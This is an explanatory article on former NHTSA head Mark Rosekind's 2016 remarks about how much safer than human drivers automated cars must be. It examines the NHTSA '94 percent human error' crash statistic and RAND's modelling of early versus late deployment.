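# Mark Rosekind on how safe automated cars must be before they are deployed

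## What did Rosekind say about how safe automated cars must be?

Mark Rosekind is an American safety scientist who headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, from 2014 to 2017. In 2016 the agency was writing its first policy on automated vehicles, meaning vehicles whose system does all the driving in at least some conditions. At conferences that year, Rosekind discussed how safe these vehicles had to be. His best-known answer was that they should start out two times better than what was already on the road. He also said that the country could not wait for them to be perfect. Together, these remarks imply that a car that drives only as well as a person is not safe enough to deploy, but that a car should not be held back just because it still makes mistakes.

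Rosekind came to road safety from sleep research. After a doctorate at Yale, he ran a NASA program on keeping pilots and astronauts awake, he said in *Zoox’s Journey to Safety with Mark R. Rosekind*, a 2022 Siemens podcast. He also said that his father, a San Francisco motorcycle policeman, died on duty when a driver ran a red light and hit him. President Obama appointed Rosekind to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes and makes recommendations it can't enforce. He served there from 2010 to 2014, according to a biography from Start School Later. In 2014 Obama made him administrator of NHTSA, which can write and enforce rules. He joined Zoox, a robotaxi developer that Amazon now owns, as chief safety innovation officer in April 2017, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Dr. Mark Rosekind*.

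### How NHTSA regulates cars

In March 2016, Rosekind (2016) reminded an industry audience in Dearborn, Michigan, that NHTSA writes minimum standards and each manufacturer must certify that its own vehicles comply. The agency does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it investigates defects that turn up later and can have the vehicles recalled. It tends to write a new standard late in a technology's life, after carmakers have introduced something like the air bag, it has proved effective, and their designs have converged.

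The standards in 2016 also assumed a human driver. Volpe, a Department of Transportation research center, had just reviewed them for obstacles to self-driving cars. It found few for cars with ordinary controls, but some major ones for cars without them.

The process Rosekind described did not require a manufacturer to show that its software drove better than a person. A company could certify that an automated car of conventional design met the existing standards and sell it, and NHTSA would step in if something went wrong. Requiring software to be "two times better" would have taken a new step in the process, or at least a new standard.

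### "Two times better"

In March 2016 Rosekind was not yet giving a number, and his prepared speech in Dearborn has none. In an interview around the same event, published as Automotive World's *Key takeaways*, he predicted that an automated car would crash, that someone would be hurt or killed, and that NHTSA would get the first call. "You're not going to get perfection," he said. Asked whether a slightly imperfect car that could save lives was better than waiting for a perfect one, he replied that if technology offered a chance to save some of those lives, "we have to do that." Martin Kahl, in *COMMENT*, a column on the event, summarized the message as not letting perfect get in the way of good.

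Rosekind gave the number on June 8, 2016, at the TU-Automotive conference in Novi, Michigan. Two news agencies covered his appearance in rather different ways.

Bloomberg's report, which Insurance Journal carried, presents the remark as a demand. Rosekind said he wanted to "throw the gauntlet down" and added, "We need to start with two times better." He said a higher bar was necessary if safety was actually to be a benefit. The report opens by saying that self-driving cars must increase safety at least twofold to substantially reduce road deaths.

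The Reuters version, in Fortune's *New Federal Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars Coming This July*, presents Rosekind's remark as a concession that the technology does not have to be perfect to be acceptable. Its quotation is also milder: "I'd say start at two times." The reporter added the words that follow, "better than conventional vehicles."

The two accounts are compatible, and he may well have made the point twice. Both include the word "start," so he meant twofold as an initial standard that would presumably rise. Neither quotation includes a unit. The standard most naturally means half the harm per mile that human drivers cause, but Rosekind did not specify miles, which harm, or which drivers, so anyone who wanted to hold a company to the remark would have to define these first.

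### San Francisco, July 2016

Six weeks later Rosekind returned to the subject, and by then two things weighed on it. Road deaths were climbing after years of improvement. NHTSA counted 32,675 in 2014 and 35,092 in 2015, a rise of about 7 percent. (Bloomberg's June report had put the 2015 toll at 38,300, well above the agency's own count, which makes the increase look more than twice as steep.)

The other was a crash in Florida in May, when a Tesla with the company's Autopilot system engaged hit a truck turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The news had been public for about three weeks. Press reports imprecisely called it the first known death in an autonomous vehicle. Autopilot could steer and change lanes, but it was a driver-assistance system that needed a person's constant attention, so the crash was not evidence about cars that do all the driving. Still, it set off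 a public argument about whether the government was letting this technology onto the road too easily.

Rosekind spoke at the Automated Vehicles Symposium in San Francisco on July 20, and NHTSA published the speech, as delivered, in *Remarks* (2016). He would not comment on open investigations, but he said that incidents would happen, that every other automated vehicle could learn from the data from each one, and that "no one incident will derail" the department's pursuit of lifesaving technology. Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Regulator on Tesla Autopilot Death Says One Incident Won’t Derail Tech*, reported from the hall that he delivered this last line forcefully. In the same passage Rosekind promised that NHTSA would use its powers to investigate and take whatever action was necessary, so the line commits the agency to less than it might seem to.

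"In my opinion, equivalency is not good enough," Rosekind said. He argued that automated vehicles should not be deployed when they were just as safe as human drivers, "or really, as dangerous." He said they had to be much safer, and asked how much: "Two times safer? Five times? Ten times?"

Rosekind left open how safe automated cars must be and raised the harder question of what "safer" means and whether regulators should count crashes or fatalities. He gave the example of a child running into the road, which makes an automated car brake so hard that the car behind taps its bumper. That could be recorded as a crash or as a life saved. He said he had spent a year asking manufacturers, software developers, safety advocates and academics what the new measures should be.

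Rosekind did not simply repeat the June figure in San Francisco, so the speech is poor evidence that he had settled on two. He did not retract it either, since two was the lowest of the three figures he offered. He did say without qualification that matching human drivers would not be enough. Bruce Brown, covering the speech for Digital Trends, noted that Rosekind had not specified how much safer the cars had to be. Brown set this beside a statement published the same week by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that Autopilot would keep its "beta" label until the company could show it was ten times safer than human drivers.

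Rosekind also made his fullest argument about perfection in this speech. He said regulators had to make sure that new technology brought no new risks, but "we also can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." With more than 35,000 people dying in a year, he said, the country should be "desperate" for new tools. He linked his hope for these tools to NHTSA's figure that 94 percent of crashes trace back to human choice or error.

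### "Cannot wait for perfect"

Headlines picked up a shorter line from another appearance, in Detroit two days later, though its wording is less certain. An Ars Technica story, reposted as *Federal regulators says car makers “cannot wait for perfect” on automation* (2016), dates the remark to Friday, July 22, and quotes Rosekind telling the audience that carmakers "cannot wait for perfect" in developing and deploying self-driving technology. Jeff Sanford repeated that version in the trade press, but Electrek, crediting John Stoll of the Wall Street Journal, quotes Rosekind as saying "can't wait until it's perfect."

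The versions differ only trivially in wording, but they also differ on what Rosekind was talking about. Ars Technica applies the remark to self-driving cars. Electrek, a site that covers electric vehicles, applies it to the auto industry and the use of Tesla's Autopilot, and reads it as welcome support for Tesla after the crash. If Electrek is right, Rosekind was defending driver-assistance systems that customers already use, which is a separate matter from when to release a car that needs no driver. The San Francisco transcript is safer to quote because in it he makes the same argument about automated vehicles in general.

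### What became of the number

There was some reason to expect a benchmark in the coming policy. In January, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx had promised guidelines within six months. According to Bloomberg's June report, they were to cover how companies should test self-driving cars and what benchmarks the cars must reach before they could use public roads.

The U.S. Department of Transportation released the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy on September 20, 2016 (*U.S. DOT Issues Federal Policy for Safe Testing and Deployment*, 2016). Rosekind described the policy at length to a Senate subcommittee that November, without giving a numerical threshold for safety (U.S. Senate, *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution*, 2016). The policy centered on a voluntary 15-point safety assessment. Its topics included where and when a vehicle was meant to drive itself, what it would do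 if something failed, cybersecurity, and how it communicated with people. Developers were to document how they handled each point and send NHTSA a letter explaining their approach.

The policy left the approach to them. Rosekind told the senators that this was intentional, because the government did not have all the answers and a variety of methods made it more likely that someone would find the best one. He did not specify in his prepared statement or opening remarks how many times safer than human drivers automated cars must be. The twofold standard came from a remark at a conference and was never a rule.

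Rosekind gave several reasons for choosing guidance over rules, mainly that rules took so long to make. He said in San Francisco that recent rules on enhanced air bags, rear-visibility cameras and electronic stability control had taken six, eight and ten years, while a company could now change a car's software overnight. In Novi he had joked that the industry would be "on version 238.32" by the time the government got its regulations out. He also argued against doing nothing, telling a public hearing in April that without NHTSA, "people are going to just keep putting stuff out on the road" (Fortune, 2016). States were also starting to write their own laws. But he said in July that there would "without question" be rules for highly automated vehicles one day.

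The argument from speed works well against detailed technical requirements, which new software would soon make outdated, but less well against a numerical bar. A requirement to cause half as much harm per mile as human drivers would not specify any sensors or code, so it would not go out of date with the next update. The likelier obstacle is that nobody had agreed on what to count, as Rosekind himself had said in San Francisco. NHTSA also had no procedure for applying such a bar before sale. In 2016, the policy only listed premarket approval among 12 new tools for lawmakers and others to consider. Under that system, the government would check a vehicle before it reached the market.

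### After NHTSA

Fortune (2017) reported Rosekind's move to Zoox on April 3, just under ten months after the Novi remark. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected the next day. Its privacy project director, John Simpson, who had argued at the April 2016 hearing that self-driving cars were not ready, alleged that Rosekind had been looking for work in the industry while NHTSA was drafting its guidance. Simpson said the public could therefore have no confidence in the guidance. His accusation concerns Rosekind's motive, and the 2016 remarks should be judged on their content. But from April 2017 on, Rosekind was speaking for a company that needed the public and regulators to accept its vehicle.

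Velodyne Lidar, a maker of sensors for autonomous vehicles, published *An Interview with Mark Rosekind, Chief Safety Innovation Officer at Zoox* in 2019. In it, Rosekind still made the argument about road deaths but no longer gave a threshold for how safe the vehicles must be. He called them perhaps the greatest opportunity in road safety in a century.

His last known statement is from the 2022 Siemens podcast, where the host asked him how safe is safe enough. "It's the question of the last 100 years," Rosekind replied. He said the country had never answered it for ordinary cars, and he thought it "kind of naive" to suppose that anyone had the measures, methods or data to define it for a new technology. This was the first topic he would want to discuss if the government gathered the whole industry in one room. He also said that the benefits of automated vehicles still had to be proved. He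 advised Zoox's engineers, who often had no regulation to consult, to set the bar for safety where they thought it needed to be.

That falls well short of a challenge. An executive whose company might have to meet a number has an obvious reason not to suggest one. But Rosekind had already posed the figure as a question in July 2016, when he was still the regulator, so his change of employer can't be the whole explanation. He left Zoox in 2022, according to AASM's *Mark R. Rosekind, Ph.D* (2024).

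As of August 2026, the United States still had no federal performance standards for automated vehicles, and developers largely decided for themselves when their cars were safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). NHTSA was by then removing requirements that made sense only for human drivers, such as the brake pedal. Safety advocates wanted it to set benchmarks for automated vehicles first, according to Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026).

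The agency now plans its own standards. Its current head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that it would seek comment on a set of "behavioral competencies," with tests to measure them. He said it aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles pass. A car could pass such tests without anyone calculating how many times safer it is than a human driver.

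## Where does the 94 percent figure come from, and what does it show?

In 2016, Rosekind cited the yearly death toll and a figure of 94 percent to explain why NHTSA wanted automated cars on the road soon. In Dearborn in March, he described the 94 percent as the share of fatal crashes for which NHTSA estimated that the "critical reason" was a human error or decision. Later that year, in *Behind the Wheel*, his slides for a lecture at Johns Hopkins University, he shortened this to "94% related to human error/choice" and put it under a heading about US roads in 2014 (Rosekind, 2016).

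By July he had dropped the terms "fatal" and "critical reason." In the San Francisco speech that NHTSA published, he said that 94 percent of crashes could be "tied back to" a human choice or error. He said the country could potentially prevent or mitigate 19 of every 20 crashes if there were a way to account for all those choices. In *DOT and NHTSA's Efforts to Accelerate the Safe Deployment*, Rosekind (2016) told senators in November that the figure represented the "untold potential" of automated vehicles, and that fully self-driving cars might eliminate traffic deaths.

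All these versions go back to one field study, which supports some of them much better than others.

### How the survey worked

In 2005 Congress authorized NHTSA to study what happens just before a crash, largely to help engineers develop and evaluate new crash-avoidance systems such as lane-departure warnings. NHTSA described the method of the resulting survey, known as NMVCCS, in its report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008).

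The researchers sampled in stages, choosing areas across the country, then times of day, then days of the week. Within each slot they listened to police and ambulance radio and drove out to crashes until they reached one that qualified. The crash had to have happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and brought out an ambulance crew. The police and at least one of the first three vehicles involved had to still be there when the researcher arrived. One of those three vehicles also had to be a car or other light passenger vehicle damaged enough to need a tow. The sample therefore excludes minor scrapes and crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving is presumably more common.

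Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators examined about 5,470 qualifying crashes. Statisticians then weighted each crash by the reciprocal of its chance of selection, so a crash with a 1-in-400 chance represents 400 crashes. The weights add up to about 2.19 million crashes, an average of about 400 for each one investigated.

At the scene, a researcher interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and recorded about 600 pieces of information. The researcher then described the crash as a chain of events, starting with what the vehicle was doing before anything went wrong. Next came the "critical pre-crash event," which made the collision imminent, such as running off the edge of the road. The "critical reason" was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. Researchers normally assigned only one critical reason to each crash.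 They listed everything else they found, such as rain, fatigue or worn tires, as "associated factors," without judging whether these had contributed.

The 94 percent figure appears in NHTSA's two-page brief *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015). Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in an estimated 94 percent of crashes, give or take 2.2 points. They assigned it to a vehicle in about 2 percent and to the environment, such as a slick road or glare, in another 2 percent. They could not determine it in the remaining 2 percent.

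Recognition errors, such as distraction or failing to look properly, made up 41 percent of the driver group. Decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap, made up 33 percent, and performance errors, such as overcorrecting, made up 11 percent. Another 7 percent were cases like falling asleep, and the rest were "other." These are shares of the driver group, so recognition errors were the critical reason in about 39 percent of all crashes.

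### What a critical reason leaves out

In its 2015 brief, NHTSA warned in italics that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. The agency had acknowledged in 2008 that picking a single reason could be subjective.

Two crashes show how much can depend on that choice. In one worked example from the 2008 report, a pickup driver tried to accelerate past a minivan on a wet highway, felt the rear end slip and lost control. The pickup's rear tires had 1/32 of an inch of tread. NHTSA chose the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the investigators coded the critical reason as a decision error by the driver, who was going too fast for heavy rain.

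*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes another crash from the same survey. A car going downhill around a wet curve, near the speed limit, hydroplaned and hit a utility pole. Its rear tires had no tread left. Investigators coded the tires as the critical reason and listed driving too fast for the conditions as an associated factor. Both crashes involved bald tires, rain and speed, but only the pickup crash counted toward the 94 percent. The pickup driver was accelerating to pass, which may explain the difference, but either crash could reasonably have been coded the other way.

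The 2 percent figure for vehicles is probably the least reliable. Researchers checked the vehicles only by eye and from the outside, and NHTSA cautioned that the results might not represent internal problems.

Rosekind's March wording correctly uses the survey's own term, "critical reason," but wrongly refers to "fatal crashes." To be included in the survey, a crash had to involve an ambulance and a tow truck, but not a death. In the weighted sample, 0.8 percent of the drivers were killed, and nearly half were unhurt. Human error may well matter as much in fatal crashes, or more, but the 94 percent figure is not an estimate of its role in them.

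In July he corrected "fatal" by dropping the word, but "crashes" alone is too broad for a survey that skipped minor ones. "Tied back to" suggests that investigators traced each crash to its origin in a human mistake, but they recorded something close to the end of the chain of events leading to the crash. The heading on the March slides is off by years, since the last crash in the survey happened in 2007.

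His inference about 19 of every 20 crashes was more guarded than it sounds. He made it conditional on dealing with every human error, and he said "prevent or mitigate," which would include crashes that still happen but do less damage. The figure doesn't support the hope he offered the senators of no traffic deaths at all, because removing every driver error would still leave the other 6 percent of crashes.

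### The critics, and NHTSA's retreat

Doubts about the statistic predate Rosekind's speeches. In 2013 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, discussed the broader claim that human error at least partly causes some ninety percent of crashes. He called it "a fine place to start" a discussion of automated driving but a bad place to end one. NHTSA officials commonly gave the figure as 93 percent. Smith noted that this number does not appear in the 2008 report but can be calculated from its totals. The rounded totals in the 2015 brief give about 93.5, so 93 and 94 percent are the same finding. Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided speaking of causes in this context.

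One complaint is that giving a single reason per crash leaves out the role of the road, the speed limit and the vehicle's design. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* illustrates this with an imaginary crash. A driver goes 40 mph in a 30 mph zone because engineers built the road to be comfortable at 40. The driver, who has just traded a small car for a tall pickup, takes a fast turn at a corner with a wide curve and kills a pedestrian on a badly lit crosswalk. The critical reason would be the driver's failure to yield, which would be accurate but would not explain why the driver was going so fast or why the impact was fatal.

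This is a good objection to reading the figure as a list of causes, but some critics take it too far. VICE called the statistic "made up" and wrote that there was no good evidence that human error causes most crashes. But Smith had collected several older studies with similar results, and some of them examined causes. A 1979 American study found that human error was a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 percent of crashes, and a 1980 British study ranked driver error, pedestrian error or impairment first in 95 percent. Even the Streetsblog article accepts that human error plays a major role.

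Smith objected that automation "shifts some error from driver to designer." It eliminates drunk driving and texting at the wheel, but the software can also misread a scene or make a bad decision. He added that humans can be amazing drivers. The survey sampled only crashes, so it has no record of the many times a driver braked or swerved and avoided one. An automated car would have to do as well in those situations before eliminating drivers' errors made it any safer than a human driver.

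The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, on which Rosekind had once served. She was concerned that the figure draws attention away from other remedies. NHTSA's website then stated, in a section on the promise of automated vehicles, that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error." In January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that the statement was dangerous and had to change, according to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She argued that it relieved the Department of Transportation, and everybody else except drivers, of responsibility.

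Homendy expanded on this in a 2022 Streetsblog interview, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’*. She said that people who hear the number repeatedly conclude that nothing can be done unless drivers stop making terrible decisions, and that planners, engineers and regulators escape blame. She also complained that automated-vehicle companies had used the number to claim that their cars would simply fix human error. She said only that "it ain't 94 percent" when asked for the right percentage.

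It is hard to test whether the 94 percent figure has kept any city from rebuilding a dangerous road, and neither Homendy nor the other campaigners cite a case. But there is plenty of evidence that the figure has been misused. Streetsblog's earlier article quotes Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary from 2017, saying that 94 percent of accidents occur "because of human error." It also quotes a report in which an Ohio state agency argued that automated vehicles would eliminate human error. The Associated Press traced the distortion to Chao's department and to the states, but Rosekind's speeches show that he was already starting to omit the qualifications in 2016.

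NHTSA told the Associated Press that it would update the wording, and within days it removed the figure from its materials, according to Streetsblog. Soon afterward the Department of Transportation adopted a "safe system" approach, which spreads responsibility across road design, vehicles and speeds as well as drivers.

### How many of these crashes would an automated car prevent?

The 94 percent figure can reasonably be defended given what the survey was for. NHTSA wrote in 2008 that critical reasons could help in judging how well vehicle technology counters drivers' errors. For that purpose, it makes sense to record the last failure in the chain of events leading to a crash, even if it is not the root cause. Stopping any one of those events prevents the crash, so a system that brakes for a distracted driver prevents the collision even if the road and the driver's habits stay the same. In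 the Streetsblog example, a car that reliably yielded to pedestrians would have saved the person on the crosswalk, even with the wide corner.

By the same reasoning, 94 percent isn't an upper limit on the share of crashes that automated cars could prevent. Slick roads were the critical reason in half of the crashes attributed to the environment, and a cautious automated car might slow down for ice that a person would miss. In another of the 2008 cases, investigators blamed a stop sign that was completely covered by leaves, but a car with a good map could have stopped anyway.

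But this defense shows only that driver errors are worth attacking. It doesn't show how many of them automation would prevent, and researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a safety group that insurers support, tried to estimate that from the same case files. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went beyond the single critical reason and sorted all the driver-related factors in each crash into five types:

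- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or not seeing a hazard in time
- predicting, such as misjudging what another driver would do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely
- execution, such as a botched swerve
- incapacitation, such as drink, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no possibility of incapacitation, but otherwise made the same choices as people. Such cars would avoid the 23 percent of crashes that involved only sensing errors and another 10 percent that involved incapacitation. The other 67 percent could still happen. Planning and deciding factors were present in 41 percent of all crashes, execution factors in 23 percent and predicting factors in 17 percent, with some crashes counted under more than one.

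IIHS's *Status Report* gives a simpler breakdown that adds up to Rosekind's 94 percent. It attributes 61 percent of crashes to poor driving decisions, 23 percent to problems detecting hazards and 10 percent to incapacitation. The institute disputed the assumption that removing the driver would prevent all of these crashes, but not the total itself.

Rosekind's examples in July 2016 included drunk drivers, people asleep at the wheel and a man who hit a tree while playing Pokémon. An automated car avoids these failures almost by definition. Speeding past a school, which he also mentioned, is different because someone has to decide how fast the car will go. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), a car's designers will have to put safety ahead of the rider's preferences when the two conflict.

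PAVE (2020), an education group whose members include self-driving companies, objected the same day that automated cars can be programmed never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had found speeding in 23 percent of crashes and illegal maneuvers in 15 percent. PAVE added these to the original third and got 72 percent, which it considered much closer to the technology's real potential.

PAVE was right that the one-third figure was not a forecast. The researchers had said it applied only if automated cars drove too much like people, and headlines tended to leave out that condition. However, PAVE's own total is probably somewhat high because it would count a crash twice if it involved both speeding and an illegal turn. Mueller noted in later slides that a crash could have more than one planning factor, and the four most common factors add up to 44 percent, although only 41 percent of crashes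 had any. Obeying the law is also not enough if the car mispredicts what a pedestrian will do. IIHS gave the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It had trouble identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross in front of it, and did not take the right evasive action.

So PAVE and the institute mostly disagree about what companies will build. Both think a car designed to put safety first could prevent far more than a third of crashes. PAVE assumed its members would make such cars, while the institute wanted designers and regulators to make sure companies did. According to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020), PAVE also called estimates of this kind "fundamentally speculative," a criticism that applies equally to its own estimate of 72 percent.

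### From a share of crashes to "times safer"

Rosekind's two best-known numbers are on different scales, but they can be compared. If automation prevents a share *p* of crashes, the crash rate falls to 1 − *p* of what it was, and driving becomes 1 / (1 − *p*) times safer.

| Assumption | Crashes left of every 100 | Times safer |
|---|---|---|
| A third prevented (IIHS) | 67 | 1.5 |
| Half prevented (the twofold bar) | 50 | 2 |
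| 72 percent prevented (PAVE) | 28 | 3.6 |
| 94 percent prevented | 6 | 17 |
| 19 of every 20 prevented (Rosekind, July 2016) | 5 | 20 |

When the percentage is this high, small changes in it have a large effect on the result. Rounding 94 percent up to 19 in 20 raises the result from 17 times safer to 20, and the survey's margin of error gives a range of about 12 to 26. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* lists the inference from 94 percent to "almost 20 times safer" among the myths about the technology.

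These figures also leave out any crashes that the automated cars would cause. In June 2016 Rosekind proposed that automated cars should be twice as safe, which would require a net cut of half in crashes. If they prevented all 94 of the driver crashes in every 100, they could add 44 new ones and still meet that standard. If they prevented 72, they could add 22. If they prevented only a third, they would fall short even if they caused none. There is now some data as well as assumptions. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) reports that IIHS found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars.

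The conversion counts every crash equally and is valid only if people drive as many miles as before, so it cannot show how many lives a given cut in crashes would save. But it does show that Rosekind's starting point was modest compared with the promise he attached to the 94 percent figure. A car could meet the twofold standard with a net reduction in crashes equal to little more than half of those that investigators had assigned to drivers.

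## Does waiting for perfect automated cars cost lives?

A car that met the twofold bar would still crash, and some of its crashes would kill people. Rosekind wanted such cars on the road anyway because of what human drivers would do in the meantime. In his July 2016 speech, he said that holding out for perfect cars would take "a very, very long time," and he asked how many lives the country might lose while it waited. In the transcript that NHTSA published, his argument has these steps:

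1. Human driving already kills about 35,000 people a year on US roads.
2. Automated cars that drive more safely than people would prevent some of these deaths.
3. Each year without such cars, those people die.
4. The cars would keep improving after release, because developers can pass on the lesson from one car's mistake to all the others. New human drivers repeat mistakes that thousands of people have already made.
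5. Perfect cars are a very long way off.
6. So the country should deploy automated cars before they are perfect, as long as they are much safer than human drivers and regulators do all they can to keep out new risks.

To support this, Rosekind cited NHTSA's estimate that car safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in 50 years, and he pointed out that new ones were rarely perfect. The comparison is loose, though, because an automated system takes over the driving and a seat belt does not.

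The condition about new risks also has to be read loosely. Software will make some mistakes that no person would, so a strict ban on new risks would amount to the demand for perfection he was arguing against.

### A worked example

Road crashes killed 35,092 people in 2015. A tenth of that year's driving, on trips of average danger, would account for about 3,510 of those deaths. If automated cars had done that driving, they would have prevented about 1,750 deaths that year if they were twice as safe as human drivers, and about 350 if they were only 10 percent safer.

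These figures apply if people travel no farther than before, the cars replace average drivers rather than unusually careful or drunk ones, and everyone else drives as usual. A tenth of the driving is roughly 300 billion miles a year. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, puts Waymo's whole record at just over 220 million miles. At the 2015 death rate, human driving over that distance would have led to two or three deaths. So a delay at the very start leads directly to few deaths, and leads to many only if it also delays the later years, when the fleet is large.

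Early release can also lead to more deaths overall. Suppose developers could put the 10 percent safer car on a tenth of the roads today, or wait two years and release one that is twice as safe. Releasing today averts about 700 deaths in those two years. If the early cars become twice as safe by the end of that time, those 700 lives are saved with no later loss. If they never improve, they avert 1,400 fewer deaths a year than the better cars would have, which cancels the early gain within six months after the two years end.

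A backlash could do the same damage. If early crashes led regulators to ban the cars just as they became twice as safe, 1,750 more people would die for each year the ban lasted, and about five months would be enough to cancel the gain.

### RAND's answer to Rosekind's question

Five months before Rosekind's speech, the research organization RAND described waiting for perfection as letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). In November 2017, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified this idea in a report called *The Enemy of Good*. An accompanying RAND article, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), quotes Rosekind's question about the lives lost while waiting and presents their work as an answer.

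*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes how the calculation works. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how much safer human-driven cars become, when automated cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also chooses whether automated cars lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. From these inputs, none of which it predicts, the model estimates road deaths each year with and without automated cars.

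Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios to compare three release rules. One allowed automated cars to be sold once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other two required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. Measured by deaths per mile, 75 percent safer means four times as safe, and 90 percent safer means ten times as safe.

Releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting for further improvement, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). The earlier release saved more lives under nearly all the conditions tried in the short term and under all of them in the long term, often by more than half a million, according to passages of RAND's report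 quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

The RAND article works through one pair of scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safer than human drivers at release | 10 percent | Nearly perfect |
| About 90 percent safer by | 2035 | Already at release |
| Time to reach 80 percent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
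| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A rough calculation can hold yearly road deaths constant and assume that adoption and safety rise in straight lines between the dates in the table. On those assumptions, early release saves about 1.9 times as many lives as late release, the same ratio as RAND's. Only about 7 percent of the lives saved by early release are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release saves more lives mostly because adoption starts sooner, and the early cars already do 40 percent of the driving when the late ones first go on sale in 2040.

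Kalra and Groves emphasize that cars learn faster on the road, but the speed of learning hardly matters in these two scenarios. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90 percent safer, they would save only about 2 percent fewer lives in the rough calculation. But all of them, including older cars that people have already bought, must eventually become that safe. If they all stayed only 10 percent safer, they would save less than a quarter as many lives as the late cars.

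Learning matters more if developers need a large fleet to get close to perfection, since a strict rule might then delay the cars for much longer than 20 years. Groves thought they probably do need one. In *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, Mozes (2017) quotes him as saying that nearly perfect vehicles might be "extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment." Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Mozes that the analysis was "deeply speculative," partly because nobody agreed on how to measure the cars' safety.

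Martin had a point about the totals, which are only as accurate as the inputs. Early release saved more lives in all 500 scenarios, so the result holds across many assumptions about adoption and improvement. But this doesn't give the probability that early release would save more lives in reality, because nobody knows how likely each scenario is.

### A lower bar than Rosekind's

RAND's work supports Rosekind's argument against waiting for perfect automated cars, but it also counts against his own standard of twice as safe. Halving deaths per mile is five times the improvement RAND's most permissive rule required. In the worked example, holding back a car that is 10 percent safer until it is twice as safe leads to 350 more deaths a year, for the same reason Rosekind gave for not waiting for perfection.

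Kalra had testified on the same panel as Rosekind before a U.S. Senate subcommittee in November 2016. In her written testimony, she supported the lower bar, calling it "sensible" to allow automated vehicles once they were safer than the average human driver. She added that one could even argue for releasing them earlier, if early use made them improve quickly enough. But she said there was no consensus on the question, because Americans have different values about mistakes by humans and by machines.

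She also told the senators that her spouse had co-founded a self-driving start-up. RAND later identified the company as Nuro and said that he had previously worked on Google's driverless car and that neither he nor the companies had influenced the research. The connection is a good reason to check her assumptions, which anyone can do using the published model.

By 2017 Kalra was more cautious, saying the right bar was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a major backlash to a crash could halt the industry. The report likewise concluded that a "middle ground" might save the most lives. Rosekind's twofold bar would fall in that range, but the case for it depends on how the public would react, which the lives-saved totals don't show.

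Others took the argument further than Rosekind did. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cited his goal of zero deaths when it warned NHTSA that its proposed policy might increase deaths by slowing the technology down. At the Senate hearing, Paul Brubaker, who led an industry-backed alliance, described the harm from delay as "lost members of our families" and opposed government approval of designs before sale. Almost any safeguard takes time, so this reasoning can be used against all of them unless someone also estimates how many deaths each would prevent.

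### Objections

Rosekind took seriously the risk that early crashes might destroy public trust. He closed his Senate testimony with President Obama's warning that the quickest way to "slam the brakes on innovation" was for the public to lose confidence in its safety. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, cited a precedent in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). He told a House subcommittee that weak regulation of the railroads had led to fatal accidents and then a public backlash that held back innovation for decades.

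So far, though, the industry has survived individual disasters. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, but Waymo still reached its 220 million miles. The danger to trust is also a reason to require automated cars to be safer than human drivers, since safer cars crash less often. This is the best argument Rosekind could give for holding back a car that was only 10 percent safer.

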